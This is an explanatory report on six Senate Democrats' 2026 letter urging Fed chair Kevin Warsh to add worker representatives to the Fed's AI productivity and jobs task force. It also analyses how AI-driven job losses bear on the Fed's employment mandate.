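# The Senate Democrats' request for worker representation on the Federal Reserve's AI task force

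## The Federal Reserve and its task force on productivity and jobs

On 12 August 2026, six Democrats on the US Senate Banking Committee wrote to Kevin Warsh, chair of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank. That summer Warsh had set up a task force to study how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect productivity and jobs, and had picked three outsiders to lead it, all of whom work in or invest in the technology industry. The senators asked him to add people who represent workers and have no financial ties to the AI industry. How much the request matters depends on what the task force can influence, which in turn depends on how the Fed works.

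### Who decides, and toward what goals

The Fed consists of a Board of Governors in Washington and twelve regional Reserve Banks, in cities such as New York, Richmond and San Francisco. The US president nominates the seven governors and the Senate confirms them. Each Reserve Bank's directors choose its president, with the Board's approval.

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets interest rates. When every seat is full, seven governors and twelve Reserve Bank presidents take part in its discussions, but only twelve people vote: the governors, the president of the New York Fed, and four of the other presidents, who take one-year turns. The chair leads the meetings and speaks for the committee but has only one vote, and other members have not always sided with Warsh. At the July 2026 meeting, the committee split 9 to 3 over leaving its rate unchanged, according to the Federal Reserve's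 *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026).

Since 1977, Congress has required the Fed to pursue maximum employment and stable prices, which economists call the dual mandate. The statute also mentions moderate long-term interest rates, which officials generally expect to follow from stable prices. The Fed aims for inflation of 2 percent a year, measured by a price index of consumer spending. Warsh (2026) called this "a firm, fixed target" in *In Our Time*, his August speech at the Fed's annual gathering in Jackson Hole.

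The Fed has no numerical target for employment. Maximum employment means the highest level of employment the economy can sustain without pushing up inflation, and officials have to infer that level from unemployment, wages, hiring and other indicators they consider informative. In his Jackson Hole speech, Warsh judged that the labor market, with unemployment at 4.1 percent, was consistent with full employment. Because inflation was at 3.7 percent, he wanted the Fed to concentrate on prices for now.

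### How interest rates act on prices and hiring

The Fed pursues both goals mainly through the federal funds rate, which is the rate banks charge each other for overnight loans. When the FOMC raises it, the prime rate that banks use to price many consumer loans usually rises too, and most credit card rates follow, as International Business Times UK's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh's New Plan* explains. Fixed-rate mortgages and car loans respond less directly because they depend more on longer-term bond yields.

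When credit costs more, households put off purchases and companies put off investment. Companies that sell less have less reason to raise prices or hire. A rate cut has the opposite effect. People borrow and spend more, companies hire, and prices rise if companies cannot produce enough to meet the extra demand. Changing rates therefore pushes employment and prices in the same direction, which is a problem when high inflation calls for higher rates and a weak labor market calls for lower ones.

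Warsh denies that the Fed faces a "cruel choice" between the two, a phrase he used in June 2026 at his first press conference as chair. In October, after the Fed had raised its rate for the first time in three years, to a range of 3.75 to 4 percent, he again told reporters that the goal was not to "throw people out of work", according to Business Today's *US Fed holds interest rates steady, plans reduced rate setting meetings*. He may well be right over several years, since high inflation also damages growth. In the short run, though, a rate increase lowers inflation largely by reducing demand for goods and services, which also reduces demand for the workers who provide them.

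AI bears on monetary policy through productivity, or output per hour worked. Before he took office in May 2026, Warsh argued that AI could raise productivity enough for the economy to grow without worsening inflation. *Fed Chairman Warsh names members of monetary policy task forces* (Mena and Buchwald, 2026) reports that he said in 2025 that a meaningful and sustained boost to productivity could justify rate cuts. *Fed's Warsh to take stock of AI revolution* (Saphir and Schneider) describes his view as having since become more nuanced, because nobody knows when the productivity gains will arrive and the investment needed to get them may itself be inflationary.

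Several of Warsh's colleagues are more worried than he is that building data centers has driven up demand for chips, electricity and copper, and with it the price of phones and computers, according to Rugaber (2026), in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*. The Fed's vice chair, Philip Jefferson, has also argued that if AI permanently speeds up productivity growth, companies will want to invest more and will compete for funds, so interest rates could settle higher even if inflation falls. The task force's findings on how much AI raises productivity, and how soon, would therefore bear directly on the disagreement about rates.

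### The five task forces

Warsh announced the task force on 17 June 2026, after his first FOMC meeting as chair. It was one of five that would review how the Fed conducts monetary policy. The Federal Reserve (2026) published the five task forces' objectives and the names of their leaders on 9 July.

| Task force | Subject | Outside leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Communications | How the Fed explains its deliberations and decisions | Peter Fisher (University of Washington); Arminio Fraga (Gávea Investimentos, former head of Brazil's central bank); Mervyn King (former governor, Bank of England) |
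| Balance sheet policy | The costs and benefits of the Fed's current approach to its balance sheet | Karen Dynan (Harvard); Raghuram Rajan (Chicago, former head of India's central bank); Jeremy Stein (Harvard, former Fed governor) |
| Data | Better and faster information about the economy | Raj Chetty (Harvard); Doug McMillon (former head of Walmart); Kevin Murphy (Chicago) |
| Productivity and jobs | The economic impact of AI and similar technologies | Marc Andreessen (Andreessen Horowitz); Charles I. Jones (Stanford, on leave at Anthropic); Asha Sharma (Microsoft) |
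| Inflation frameworks | What drives inflation and how the Fed responds | Greg Mankiw (Harvard); Thomas Sargent (New York University); William White (C.D. Howe Institute) |

Nine of the fifteen leaders are professors. The productivity and jobs group is the only one in which most of the leaders currently run businesses. Based on the positions the Fed listed, none of the fifteen comes from a union or other workers' organization.

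Three outsiders lead each of the five groups, and the Fed supplies staff. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference* (2026), which covers the June announcement, Warsh said he was looking for some of the most significant talent at the Board and the Reserve Banks to lend to the groups for some months, so that the leaders would know what the Fed's own analysts think. He told the groups to start from first principles, examine current practice, consider alternatives and propose next steps. They operate independently and produce findings for the FOMC.

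Warsh expected the five groups to begin within a couple of weeks and to give the Fed some framing of the issues from the fall. He expected most, if not all, of them to finish by the end of the year. They worked out of public view until a one-day conference in San Francisco on 16 November, the only public event any of them had scheduled.

The task force cannot change interest rates. "We're not outsourcing decisions to anybody," Warsh said in June, adding that the nineteen people around the FOMC table could accept some recommendations and reject others. At Jackson Hole he said that the recommendations would have no bearing on the rate decisions then in front of the committee, and that he saw the work as an investment for later ones. Tom Barkin, president of the Richmond Fed and one of the nineteen, told Reuters before the November conference that he hoped to hear the strongest evangelist for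 AI and also "the strongest possible other view", and that he and his colleagues would then "wrestle with it".

This makes the choice of leaders less important, but not trivial. Mint's *Warsh says Fed is gaming out how AI could reshape economy*, a Wall Street Journal report, describes the task forces as part of an effort to get Warsh's colleagues to agree to changes in how they work. People who frame the questions and have Fed staff to help answer them can shape what a committee discusses without a vote.

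### The productivity and jobs group

The Fed's one-sentence charge to the task force is to "assess the economic impact of new general-purpose technologies, including artificial intelligence" in order "to inform the Federal Reserve's policy judgments". General-purpose technologies spread through most of the economy and change the way many industries operate, as electricity and the computer did.

On 29 September, President Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" in government use. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the signing as the start of "the era of super intelligence". The Fed now writes "super intelligence (SI)", and the San Francisco Fed's *Productivity and Jobs Task Force Conference* (2026), the web page for the November event, restates the task force's charge with the new term but leaves its subject unchanged.

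Employment is within the task force's remit, at least as far as it bears on monetary policy. The group's charge does not mention jobs, though its name does, and the charge alone might suggest a focus on growth and productivity, with employment as one effect among many. But Warsh said in June that the group would explore what the new technologies imply for the Fed "in pursuit of our employment and inflation mandates", and the Fed quotes that sentence on the task force's page. Retraining, unemployment insurance and labor law, which can help people who lose their jobs, are the responsibility of Congress and the states, and the Fed has no tools for any of them.

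Marc Andreessen is cofounder and general partner of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that buys stakes in young companies. Charles I. Jones is a professor of economics at Stanford University, on leave at Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. Asha Sharma is an executive vice president at Microsoft and chief executive of Xbox, its video game business.

Press reports often call these three the task force's "members", and Saphir and Schneider describe Andreessen as its chair. The Fed gives all three the same title, "task force leader", and lists nobody else on the group's page.

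### The six senators and the force of their letter

The signers were Raphael Warnock (Georgia), Jack Reed (Rhode Island), Lisa Blunt Rochester (Delaware), Elizabeth Warren (Massachusetts), Chris Van Hollen (Maryland) and Andy Kim (New Jersey). Warren signed as ranking member, the most senior member from the minority party. The committee had eleven Democrats and thirteen Republicans when that Congress began in January 2025, so the signers were just over half of its Democrats. No Republican signed, and neither did Tina Smith of Minnesota, a Democrat who had raised similar questions with Warsh at a hearing in July.

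Such a letter has no legal force. The senators could only "request" and "urge", as they do in the text that the Office of Senator Warnock (2026) published. The committee has the power to subpoena documents or testimony, and Republicans held the majority on it. In 2017, the Justice Department's lawyers took the view that individual members of Congress, including ranking members, cannot conduct oversight of the executive branch on their own authority. Agencies often answer members' letters anyway, as a courtesy or because ignoring them would look bad.

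The senators also could not rely on the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires most federal agencies to balance the points of view on their outside advisory panels, because it exempts the Federal Reserve by name. Congress cannot use the annual budget to pressure the Fed, because the Fed pays its expenses out of its own income, chiefly interest on the securities it holds. Congress would have had to pass a law to force the Fed to include a worker representative on the task force.

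The six senators could make their request public and keep asking. A public letter gives reporters something to ask the chair about and makes it noticeable if he doesn't respond. Senators in the minority can also vote against nominees to the Board of Governors and slow their confirmation, although they cannot block a nominee the majority supports. They can also question the chair in person, since federal law requires him to report to Congress twice a year. Warsh appeared before the committee for this purpose on 15 July. His next appearance would normally be in February 2027, after the date by which he expected the task forces to have finished.

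## What the senators asked and how Warsh answered

### The hearing on 15 July

Senators first pressed Warsh about the task force in person at his July report to Congress, four weeks before the letter. The Senate Banking Committee's hearing notice, *The Semiannual Monetary Policy Report to the Congress* (2026), lists him as the only witness. He had been in office for seven weeks, and the Fed had named the task force leaders six days before the hearing.

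Warsh often referred to the five task forces in his answers that day, which gives senators a reason to ask who is on them. When John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked how the Fed would tell temporary inflation from permanent inflation, Warsh replied, "You use five task forces to get to the big and hard questions," according to AP's *Fed chair Warsh sidesteps Senate questions on inflation, AI, contact with Trump* (2026). Later that month, the Washington Post described "There's a task force for that" as his stock answer, in a passage that Political Wire's *The New Fed Chair Won't Tell You What He Thinks* (2026) reproduced.

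Tina Smith of Minnesota asked first and objected to each leader. She said that Andreessen had made billions from AI and was a huge donor to President Trump, that Sharma had recently overseen the layoffs of thousands of Xbox employees, and that Jones was doing research for one of the world's most powerful AI companies. She then asked whether anyone on the task force had experience in the labor market or could bring the perspective of an employer rather than an investor.

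Warsh called this a fair question. He said the three were among the smartest people he knew, and that Jones's academic work had focused on how technology shocks affect labor markets, "both the good and the bad". He added that he and his 18 FOMC colleagues would merely take the group's recommendations into account. FedScoop's *Fed won't outsource AI decisions to task force helmed by tech titans* reports that he told Smith the Fed had outsourced "a bunch of thinking about this massive technology shock" to the three people, but not the decision.

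Smith tried again, asking who would bring the perspective of working people and suggesting a labor leader or a labor economist with expertise in wage stagnation. She also questioned the leaders' credibility, saying that workers who fear for their jobs might not trust people who are likely to get richer from AI. Warsh replied, "if you think they have a credibility deficit, I don't", but said he expected the task force to "hear from folks that will be affected" by AI at work, and from employers.

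That was the most concrete answer any senator got from Warsh on the subject, but it is still much less than a seat on the task force. If the task force takes testimony from workers, its leaders would choose the witnesses and decide how to use the testimony.

Raphael Warnock of Georgia cited a Bloomberg analysis that put AI spending at about 8 percent of US gross domestic product, and asked what would happen to the economy and people's retirement savings if the AI companies never became profitable. Warsh said that capital for them would dry up and that booms and busts do not help the real economy. Warnock then asked for a yes-or-no answer on whether the Fed would include anyone on the task force with an alternative viewpoint on AI, such as someone who represents workers.

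Warsh gave neither. According to the transcript in *Warnock Pushes Federal Reserve Chair Kevin Warsh to Implement Artificial Intelligence Policy*, from Senator Warnock's office, Warsh said that one of the three was an academic who had written a lot about earlier technology shocks and the jobs and tasks that workers lost to machines as a result. He assured Warnock that the three were "not the deciders" and that the 19 officials around the FOMC table would make up their own minds about the group's conclusions.

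The first half of that reply did not answer the question. A professor who has studied displaced workers knows something about them but does not represent them, and this professor was on leave and working at an AI company. Warnock had also been careless in calling all three leaders tech executives. That is true of Sharma and roughly true of Andreessen, but Jones is an economist in a research post.

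Lisa Blunt Rochester of Delaware, who spoke later, wanted "Main Street" to have equal footing with Wall Street. She hoped to see people other than economists and technologists included, such as families, businesses and others who use AI or feel its effects. She asked how Warsh would include them in the task force and in the Fed's ongoing work.

He answered the second part better than the first. He said the Reserve Bank presidents bring in views from their communities and local businesses, and would be among those deciding what to do with the recommendations. He also committed to keeping the Fed's focus on Main Street. On membership, he pointed to the breadth of the 15 people across all five task forces, although 12 of them were working on other subjects. According to the senator's news release, carried by Capitol Releases, he told her that he had outsourced nothing to the task forces "other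 than coming up with new ideas", which is a narrower job than the "thinking" he had described to Smith.

All three senators thought somebody was missing from the task force, but they had different people in mind.

| Senator | Whom the senator wanted to hear from | How far the three leaders already fit |
|---|---|---|
| Smith | Someone with experience in the labor market | Partly: Jones has studied how technology affects labor |
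| Smith | An employer rather than an investor | Partly: Sharma runs a large business, though at a company that sells AI |
| Smith | A labor leader, or a labor economist who knows about wage stagnation | No |
| Warnock | Someone with an alternative view of AI, such as a representative of workers | Nobody represents workers |
| Blunt Rochester | Families, businesses and people who use AI or feel its effects | Businesses only, and mostly technology businesses |

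A labor economist can estimate how many people lose their jobs and how long they stay out of work, but has no duty to take their side. A union official has that duty and answers to members who can vote for someone else, but may be less useful to a group trying to model the whole economy. An employer who buys AI tools knows why companies cut some jobs and keep others, but may also want to hold down labor costs, which a union official would resist. Warsh could have met much of Smith's request by adding a labor economist, but that would not have met Warnock's request for a worker representative.

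### The press conference on 29 July

After the hearing, Roland (2026) reported in *Warsh's US Fed AI task force draws fire over his picks* that a historian of the Fed had joined Smith and Warnock in criticizing the group's makeup. Jai Kedia, an economist at the libertarian Cato Institute, defended the three leaders in the Washington Examiner's *Academics and CEOs dominate Fed advisory boards* (2026). He argued that they covered a useful range: Jones for academic research on productivity, Andreessen for his knowledge of the AI market, and Sharma because she sees companies use the tools day to day. Kedia has a point about the range, but an executive and an employee may see the daily use of AI in the same company quite differently, and only the executive is on the task force.

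Reporters raised the leaders' possible conflicts of interest at the 29 July press conference after the FOMC's meeting. In the version of their letter from the Office of Senator Warnock, the senators quote Warsh as saying he had set out to find "the best subject matter experts anywhere in the world and put them together", particularly with people who "might disagree with them". They add that he wanted each panel to have its own "family fight".

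PBS's *Fed Chair Warsh holds news conference after latest interest rate decision* includes the same phrase, but there Warsh is talking about the FOMC meeting, which had ended in three dissents: "I asked for a good family fight and I got one." He may well have used it twice. The senators' case depends less on that phrase than on his remark about experts who might disagree, which they quote him making about the task forces.

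At the hearing on 15 July, Warsh had mostly argued that the choice of leaders was not decisive because others would make the decisions. Two weeks later, he said he had chosen the leaders with care and had wanted disagreement among them. The two views are compatible, but the second gave his critics a standard of his own by which to judge the task force, and they used it in the letter.

Mena and Buchwald reported that it was unclear how the Fed had chosen the experts, and that several of the leaders had crossed paths with Warsh professionally. Financial Express' *Kevin Warsh taps AI optimists to help shape Fed's economic outlook* reports that he personally picked the AI group's three leaders. He and Andreessen have known each other for about 30 years, since their time at Stanford, and Warsh has called him a friend from college. None of this makes Andreessen unqualified. The Fed recruited 15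 prominent people in the three weeks after Warsh announced the task forces, and anyone recruiting that fast will start with people he knows. But it does make "anywhere in the world" seem a little exaggerated, and a search that starts among a chair's acquaintances in finance, universities and technology is unlikely to produce many union officials.

### The letter

The senators dated their letter 12 August, and Warnock issued a news release about it on 20 August, according to Targeted News Service. According to the main press report, FedScoop's *Democrats stump for labor representation on Fed's AI task force*, the senators sent the letter "last week". FedScoop updated that story on Monday 24 August. If the story first ran before that weekend, "last week" fits 12 August. If it first ran on the Monday, the reporter was probably counting from the news release. The senators probably wrote the letter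 on 12 August and publicized it eight days later.

The senators make their argument in a little over a page, and their tone is friendlier than in the exchanges at the hearing. They welcome the Fed's decision to study AI and write that AI could greatly improve Americans' lives. They also accept that the industry should have a say and agree with Warsh that the Fed needs a "divergence of views". Their argument has four premises, which they do not number or name, and a conclusion.

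1. The mandate claim: Congress told the Fed to promote maximum employment, and AI could disrupt the labor market, so what AI does to workers bears directly on whether the Fed can do its job.
2. The financial ties claim: all three leaders have direct financial ties to the AI industry, so the Fed risks hearing only from the people who stand to gain most from AI's spread.
3. The divergence claim: a task force whose members all have such ties cannot produce the real disagreement that Warsh himself says he wants.
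4. The first-hand knowledge claim: workers can describe how AI is changing their daily tasks, and a task force that leaves them out cannot assess AI's effect on the labor force accurately.

The senators asked Warsh to add members who have no financial ties to the AI industry and who represent workers' perspective before the task force begins issuing recommendations.

The mandate claim makes job losses from AI the Fed's business but doesn't establish who should study them. The financial ties and divergence claims are reasons to include someone from outside the industry, but that could be a university economist with no money in AI. Only the first-hand knowledge claim is a reason to include workers in particular, and the Fed could learn what they know through interviews, surveys or hearings without giving any of them a seat.

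The senators' case for a place on the task force also assumes, without saying so, that a member can do something for workers that a witness cannot. There is a reasonable case for this, since a member can propose questions, ask the staff for an analysis, and object to a draft before it goes to the FOMC, while a witness only answers the questions that the leaders choose to ask. The letter would have been stronger with a sentence or two about this, because Warsh had already offered to have the task force hear from affected people.

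The divergence claim also depends heavily on the financial ties claim. The senators infer from these ties that Andreessen, Jones and Sharma cannot really disagree, without comparing what the three have said about AI and jobs. That is a strong conclusion to draw from financial ties alone, because people who profit from the same technology may still disagree about how many jobs it will destroy.

The senators cite no research on AI and employment. All seven of their footnotes refer to the Fed's own announcements, the July press conference or the July hearing. They give no estimate or source for their statement that even a partial shift in how tasks are automated "could affect millions of jobs". This is normal for a letter making a request, but readers have to look elsewhere for evidence on all four claims.

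The senators also answered only some of what Warsh had told the committee. In response to his remark that one of the leaders was an academic, they pointed out that Jones was on leave at Anthropic. They did not mention his assurance to Smith that the task force would hear from people affected by AI, although they warned him against hearing only from those who stand to benefit. They did not reply directly to his argument that the leaders only advise. Their closest response was that more viewpoints would produce stronger conclusions and help the FOMC make better policy.

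The senators asked Warsh to add people who represent the perspective of workers. They did not ask him to remove any of the three leaders, and they did not propose a candidate themselves. They wrote of "individuals", so they presumably wanted more than one person, but they gave no number. They also left it unclear whether the new people would lead the group with the other three or join it in a lesser role. A union president, a warehouse worker or a lawyer who represents employees might each qualify.

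The senators also set no deadline for a reply, though congressional letters often do. A letter to Warsh about transparency, dated 15 July and published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), requested answers within two weeks to a numbered list of questions, starting with what he expected to happen to unemployment on the current path of interest rates. The six senators closed by saying they looked forward to "continued engagement". The looseness of their request made it easier to accept, since Warsh could have met it in several ways without dropping anyone he had chosen, but also easier to put off.

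Smith did not sign the letter, but it credits her by name with raising the issue in July. At the hearing, she had criticized the three leaders more sharply than any signer did, so the absence of her signature is weak evidence that she disagreed with the letter.

The Fed first responded through a spokesperson, who told FedScoop by email that it had received the letter and planned to reply. Four days after FedScoop added that comment to its story, Warsh gave his Jackson Hole speech, in which he asked what AI would mean for workers "and for the employment side of the Fed's mandate". According to the text the Fed published, he said the task force would help the Fed think through such questions and that his early check-ins with its leaders had been encouraging. The group was therefore already at work two weeks after the senators asked to enlarge it.

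### How much advisers can influence

Warsh's main defense to all three senators was that the task force leaders advise and the FOMC decides. This correctly describes the Fed's rules, but the senators were worried about what the FOMC's members would hear. None of the three had accused Warsh of letting Andreessen set interest rates.

Advisers without a vote can still affect a decision, starting with the choice of what to study. Somebody has to turn the task force's one-sentence charge into specific questions. The group could stay within that charge and spend its months on how much and how soon AI raises output per hour, or on which workers lose their jobs, how long they go without work and what they earn afterwards. But it has borrowed its staff for a limited time, and its report to the FOMC will not include an analysis that nobody asked for.

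The task force's leaders could also influence interest rates, without voting on them, through their choice of scenarios. Nobody can forecast the effects of AI with much confidence, so a sensible report would describe several possible futures, and readers tend to treat the middle one as the most likely. Thomas Hoenig, a former president of the Kansas City Fed, told the Washington Examiner that he did not think AI would lift productivity growth to 5 or 6 percent, or at least not for years. But if a report used 5 percent as its middle case, an FOMC member who accepted it would conclude that the economy could grow very fast without inflation, and would see less need for high interest rates. If the middle case were instead 2 percent, with a few years of higher unemployment while displaced workers looked for new jobs, the same member would worry more about unemployment.

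Finally, the leaders can select the evidence. AI companies have detailed data on how customers use their products and employ researchers to analyze the data. People who have lost their jobs have nothing comparable, and finding out what happened to them takes more effort. Even without bias, three leaders from the technology industry might rely on company data because they would know it best and could get it most quickly.

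Warsh's remarks suggest that he expects the task forces' advice to influence the Fed. He told Smith that he had outsourced thinking, and he told Kennedy that task forces were how the Fed would get to the hard questions. Financial Express wrote that the AI group might have the most influence of the five task forces on how the Fed sees future growth, productivity and monetary policy. Who writes the advice matters if it is meant to persuade Warsh's colleagues.

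One limit on that influence, however, is the Fed's staff, who support the task force and can tell its leaders when a number is wrong or a study is weak. The staff are a better safeguard against errors than against omissions, because the outsiders lead the groups and the staff assist them.

The other 18 officials on the FOMC, which would receive the task force's report, are a stronger check on an overly optimistic one. They had views on how AI would affect jobs and prices before the task force started work, and they state them publicly. In September, Fed governor Lisa Cook repeated her concern that AI would raise unemployment at least temporarily, and in November governor Michael Barr said the country should prepare for "serious short-term disruptions" to the job market, according to Saphir and Schneider.

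Their warnings also count against Warnock's claim at the hearing that Americans' worry about AI "isn't represented at the Fed", since at least two of its seven voting governors share that worry. Neither governor represents workers as a union official does, though, and neither is a leader of the task force.

This suggests a better version of Warsh's defense than the one he gave. The FOMC already includes doubters, so a panel of enthusiasts may do little harm, and may be useful if it gives the doubters the best case for the other side. On that view, the committee as a whole needs balance, but each group of advisers can lean one way. Warsh's reply to Blunt Rochester about the Reserve Bank presidents comes close to making this argument.

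It is hard to reconcile with what Warsh said on 29 July, when he wanted disagreement inside each panel. It also gives the 19 officials a difficult job. They can reject an implausible forecast that they can see, but they are less likely to notice if the task force never studied what happens to a 50-year-old bookkeeper after a layoff, unless they or their staff have been studying the same thing. Barkin, the Richmond Fed president, would get the strong opposing view he hoped for only if the task force's leaders, or whoever drew up the program for the November conference, invited someone who could argue it.

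## Maximum employment and job losses from AI

The senators' claim about the Fed's mandate looks like their safest, since Warsh ties the task force's work to the employment goal. But the Office of Senator Warnock's *Letter to Chair Warsh on the Task Force on Productivity and Jobs* (2026) also argues that a task force that leaves out workers cannot accurately assess AI's effect on that goal. Whether this follows depends on what the Fed needs to know about employment to set interest rates.

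### How officials judge maximum employment

Fed officials compare the current unemployment rate with the lowest rate the economy can sustain without pushing up inflation. Economists call this the natural, or noncyclical, rate, and it has to be estimated because nobody can observe it directly. It is above zero because some people are always between jobs, and others lack the skills employers want or live too far from suitable jobs. In a July speech, *Navigating economic shocks*, Jefferson (2026) compared unemployment of 4.2 percent with the Congressional Budget Office's estimate of 4.4 percent for the noncyclical rate. He said most observers would regard unemployment near that level as consistent with maximum employment.

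At Jackson Hole, Warsh cited, among other indicators, claims for unemployment benefits, which were near their lowest level in decades. Few people were changing jobs, which can be a sign of weakness, but he attributed this partly to the large number who had changed jobs after the pandemic. He gave little weight to wage growth as a guide to future inflation. He also said the Fed can observe economic activity but can only infer how much the economy can supply.

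Job growth has also become harder to interpret. *Jobless Growth*, an investment commentary (Roberts, 2026), reports that employers added only about 41,000 jobs a month in the year to September 2026. Growth that slow would once have suggested a recession. Yet unemployment fell from 4.4 to 4.2 percent over the same year because the labor force (people who have a job or are looking for one) shrank by about a million, with many older Americans retiring. Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, estimated that the economy now needs almost no new jobs to keep unemployment steady.

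Unemployment can therefore stay low while companies hire very few people. This is better for people who already have jobs than for new graduates, whom Warsh mentioned as an area of concern. Barr (2026), in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, called the balance between little hiring and few layoffs delicate and warned that the labor market could be especially vulnerable to a shock.

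### Weak demand and mismatch

Weak demand causes unemployment because companies need fewer workers when people spend less. A restaurant chain that lays off cooks because customers are staying home will want cooks again when customers return. Lower interest rates can speed up this recovery.

Structural unemployment arises when the available jobs do not match the skills or location of the people looking for work. Suppose a payroll clerk in Ohio loses her job to software while data center builders in Texas are short of electricians. A rate cut would lead the builders to compete harder for electricians, which would raise wages and prices long before it helped the clerk find a job. It might help her a little, since employers who are short of staff are more willing to train people, but she mainly needs new skills or a job closer to home.

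Barr said in his February speech that monetary policy can respond to a downturn but cannot change the structural factors that determine employment in the long run. A week later, Cook (2026) applied the point to AI in *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel*. If AI keeps raising productivity, the economy could grow strongly while unemployment rises, and the extra unemployment might not mean that the economy has room to expand. The Fed might then be unable to reduce unemployment without adding to inflation.

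AI could also cause both kinds of unemployment at once. Displaced workers lose their pay and spend less, so other people lose their jobs too. If more of the country's income goes to the rich, total spending may also weaken, because, as Jefferson noted, high-income households save more of what they earn. Lower interest rates could then reduce part of the unemployment that began with automation.

Unemployment from weak demand can also turn into structural unemployment. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, fears that in a recession companies would make AI-related layoffs and never rehire, according to IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs and Weigh Donald Trump's Stimulus Options*. If he is right, it would be risky for the Fed to wait until it was sure what was causing unemployment, because an early rate cut might prevent some of those layoffs.

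### What happens if AI displaces 1 percent of the labor force

Suppose that AI displaces 1 percent of the labor force and that none of these people find work right away. According to Roberts's figures, the labor force was about 170.3 million in September 2026 and the unemployment rate was 4.2 percent, so about 7.2 million people were unemployed. Another 1.7 million people would be out of work. The effect on the unemployment rate would depend on whether they kept looking for jobs, because the official count excludes people who have stopped looking.

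| | Before | After, if all keep looking | After, if half stop looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor force | 170.3 million | 170.3 million | 169.4 million |
| Unemployed | 7.2 million | 8.9 million | 8.0 million |
| Unemployment rate | 4.2% | 5.2% | 4.7% |

The same number of people lose their jobs in both cases, but the unemployment rate rises by a full percentage point in one and by half a point in the other. Anyone studying AI's effect on employment therefore needs to know both how many people lose their jobs and what they do next.

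*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models AI's economic effects through 2030. Charles I. Jones, a coauthor, is one of the task force's three leaders. In the paper's modest scenario, AI raises unemployment by 0.1 percentage points. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

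Suppose that everyone keeps looking for work and unemployment reaches 5.2 percent. An FOMC member could interpret this in two ways. If the displaced workers could fill other jobs once companies had more customers, the natural rate would still be about 4.4 percent. Unemployment would be 0.8 points too high, or about 1.4 million people, which would be a reason to cut interest rates.

If instead the displaced workers lacked the skills for the available jobs, the natural rate would have risen too, by as much as one percentage point, to 5.4 percent. Unemployment of 5.2 percent would then be slightly below the level the economy could sustain, and a rate cut would mostly raise prices.

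The Fed has made both mistakes before. By a common account, officials in the 1970s thought the economy could sustain lower unemployment than it could, kept interest rates too low and let inflation rise. In the 2010s, many officials overestimated the natural rate of unemployment. Unemployment eventually fell to 3.5 percent, well below their earlier estimates, yet inflation stayed below 2 percent for most of the decade.

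Other data can help distinguish weak demand from a mismatch between workers and jobs. When demand is weak, most industries tend to cut back together, whereas a mismatch leaves some employers unable to fill jobs while people elsewhere cannot find them. In May, Kansas City Fed president Jeffrey Schmid said that most industries had fewer employees than a year before, however much they used AI, which suggested to him that something more general was holding back hiring, according to Bloomberg's *Fed’s Williams Quips Economist Jobs Are Safe as AI Shift Unfolds*. He had also heard anecdotal evidence that employers were using AI instead of hiring, though not to replace existing workers.

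Even an FOMC member who correctly concluded that weak demand had caused the unemployment might hesitate to cut rates with inflation as high as it was in 2026. When the employment and inflation goals conflict, Jefferson said, he weighs how much harm missing each one would do and whether people still expect inflation to return to normal. If they do, the Fed may be able to put jobs first, especially if the labor market might otherwise stay weak for a long time.

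### What Fed officials expect

Warsh described three scenarios from the Fed's staff when he opened the task force's conference in San Francisco on 16 November, stressing that they were illustrations, not forecasts. In the first, AI raises productivity, workers and owners of capital share the gains, and the economy stays close to full employment. In the second, growth is again above its long-run average, but automation displaces workers who cannot easily move to other jobs, and unemployment rises above the level consistent with full employment. In the third, AI disappoints investors, share prices fall, the economy slows and unemployment rises more noticeably. The economy eventually recovers, but without the productivity gains. IANS's *US Federal Reserve Chairman warns artificial intelligence boom could displace workers* quotes his descriptions at length.

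The third scenario is the easiest for the Fed to respond to, since falling share prices and investment weaken demand, which lower rates can support. The second is much harder, and Warsh's description leaves open how the Fed should respond. Unemployment above its full-employment level is normally a reason to cut rates, but Warsh attributed the excess to automation and labor market frictions, which rate cuts do little about. Barr said that if AI permanently reduced demand for many kinds of jobs, unemployment could be higher even in a healthy economy. On that view, the full-employment level would have risen, and the Fed would have much less reason to cut. Warsh and Barr may not disagree, because Warsh may have had a shorter period in mind, but the FOMC would have to decide which description fit.

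Barr and Cook both expect the worst of the displacement to be temporary. Cook warned in February that old jobs may disappear before new ones appear, increasing unemployment and leading some people to leave the labor force. By September, according to Saphir and Schneider, she had also raised the possibility of a jump in underlying joblessness that lower interest rates could not reduce. Barr's main forecast is a painful but fairly short disruption followed by new jobs and higher real wages. He has also described a "jobless boom" in which a large share of the population can no longer find work. In November he said AI had displaced relatively few workers so far, as Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reports, though researchers disagree about whether young people in some occupations have already been harmed.

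Some of their colleagues are more optimistic. John Williams, president of the New York Fed, told a conference in May that he did not expect long-term structural unemployment, because living standards had risen in the past without it. He thought employers would have to retrain people, though. According to FedScoop, Warsh told the House in July that AI would bring more work and higher wages if it followed earlier trends. But he added that this shock was probably bigger than earlier ones, which would make them a less reliable guide.

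Officials who worry about the data center boom see inflation as the more urgent problem. Alberto Musalem, president of the St. Louis Fed, said at the same conference as Williams that rising AI share prices were also adding to demand by supporting consumer spending. He thought it risky to count on future productivity to bring inflation down. Jefferson said in November that any relief from productivity would come only later, according to CNA's *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*. Asianet Newsable's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh Pits AI Benefits Against Economic Disruption* reports that Warsh had made a similar point in October. But he did not mention inflation in his November speech, according to the AP story on WOKV's website.

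Jefferson's argument for higher rates in the long run concerns the neutral rate, the interest rate at which monetary policy neither speeds up nor slows down the economy. He thinks the extra investment would raise this rate, and that households may save less if AI leads them to expect higher incomes, which would raise it further. An interest rate that used to restrain the economy would then restrain it less. He allows that greater inequality could lower the neutral rate, because the rich would save more.

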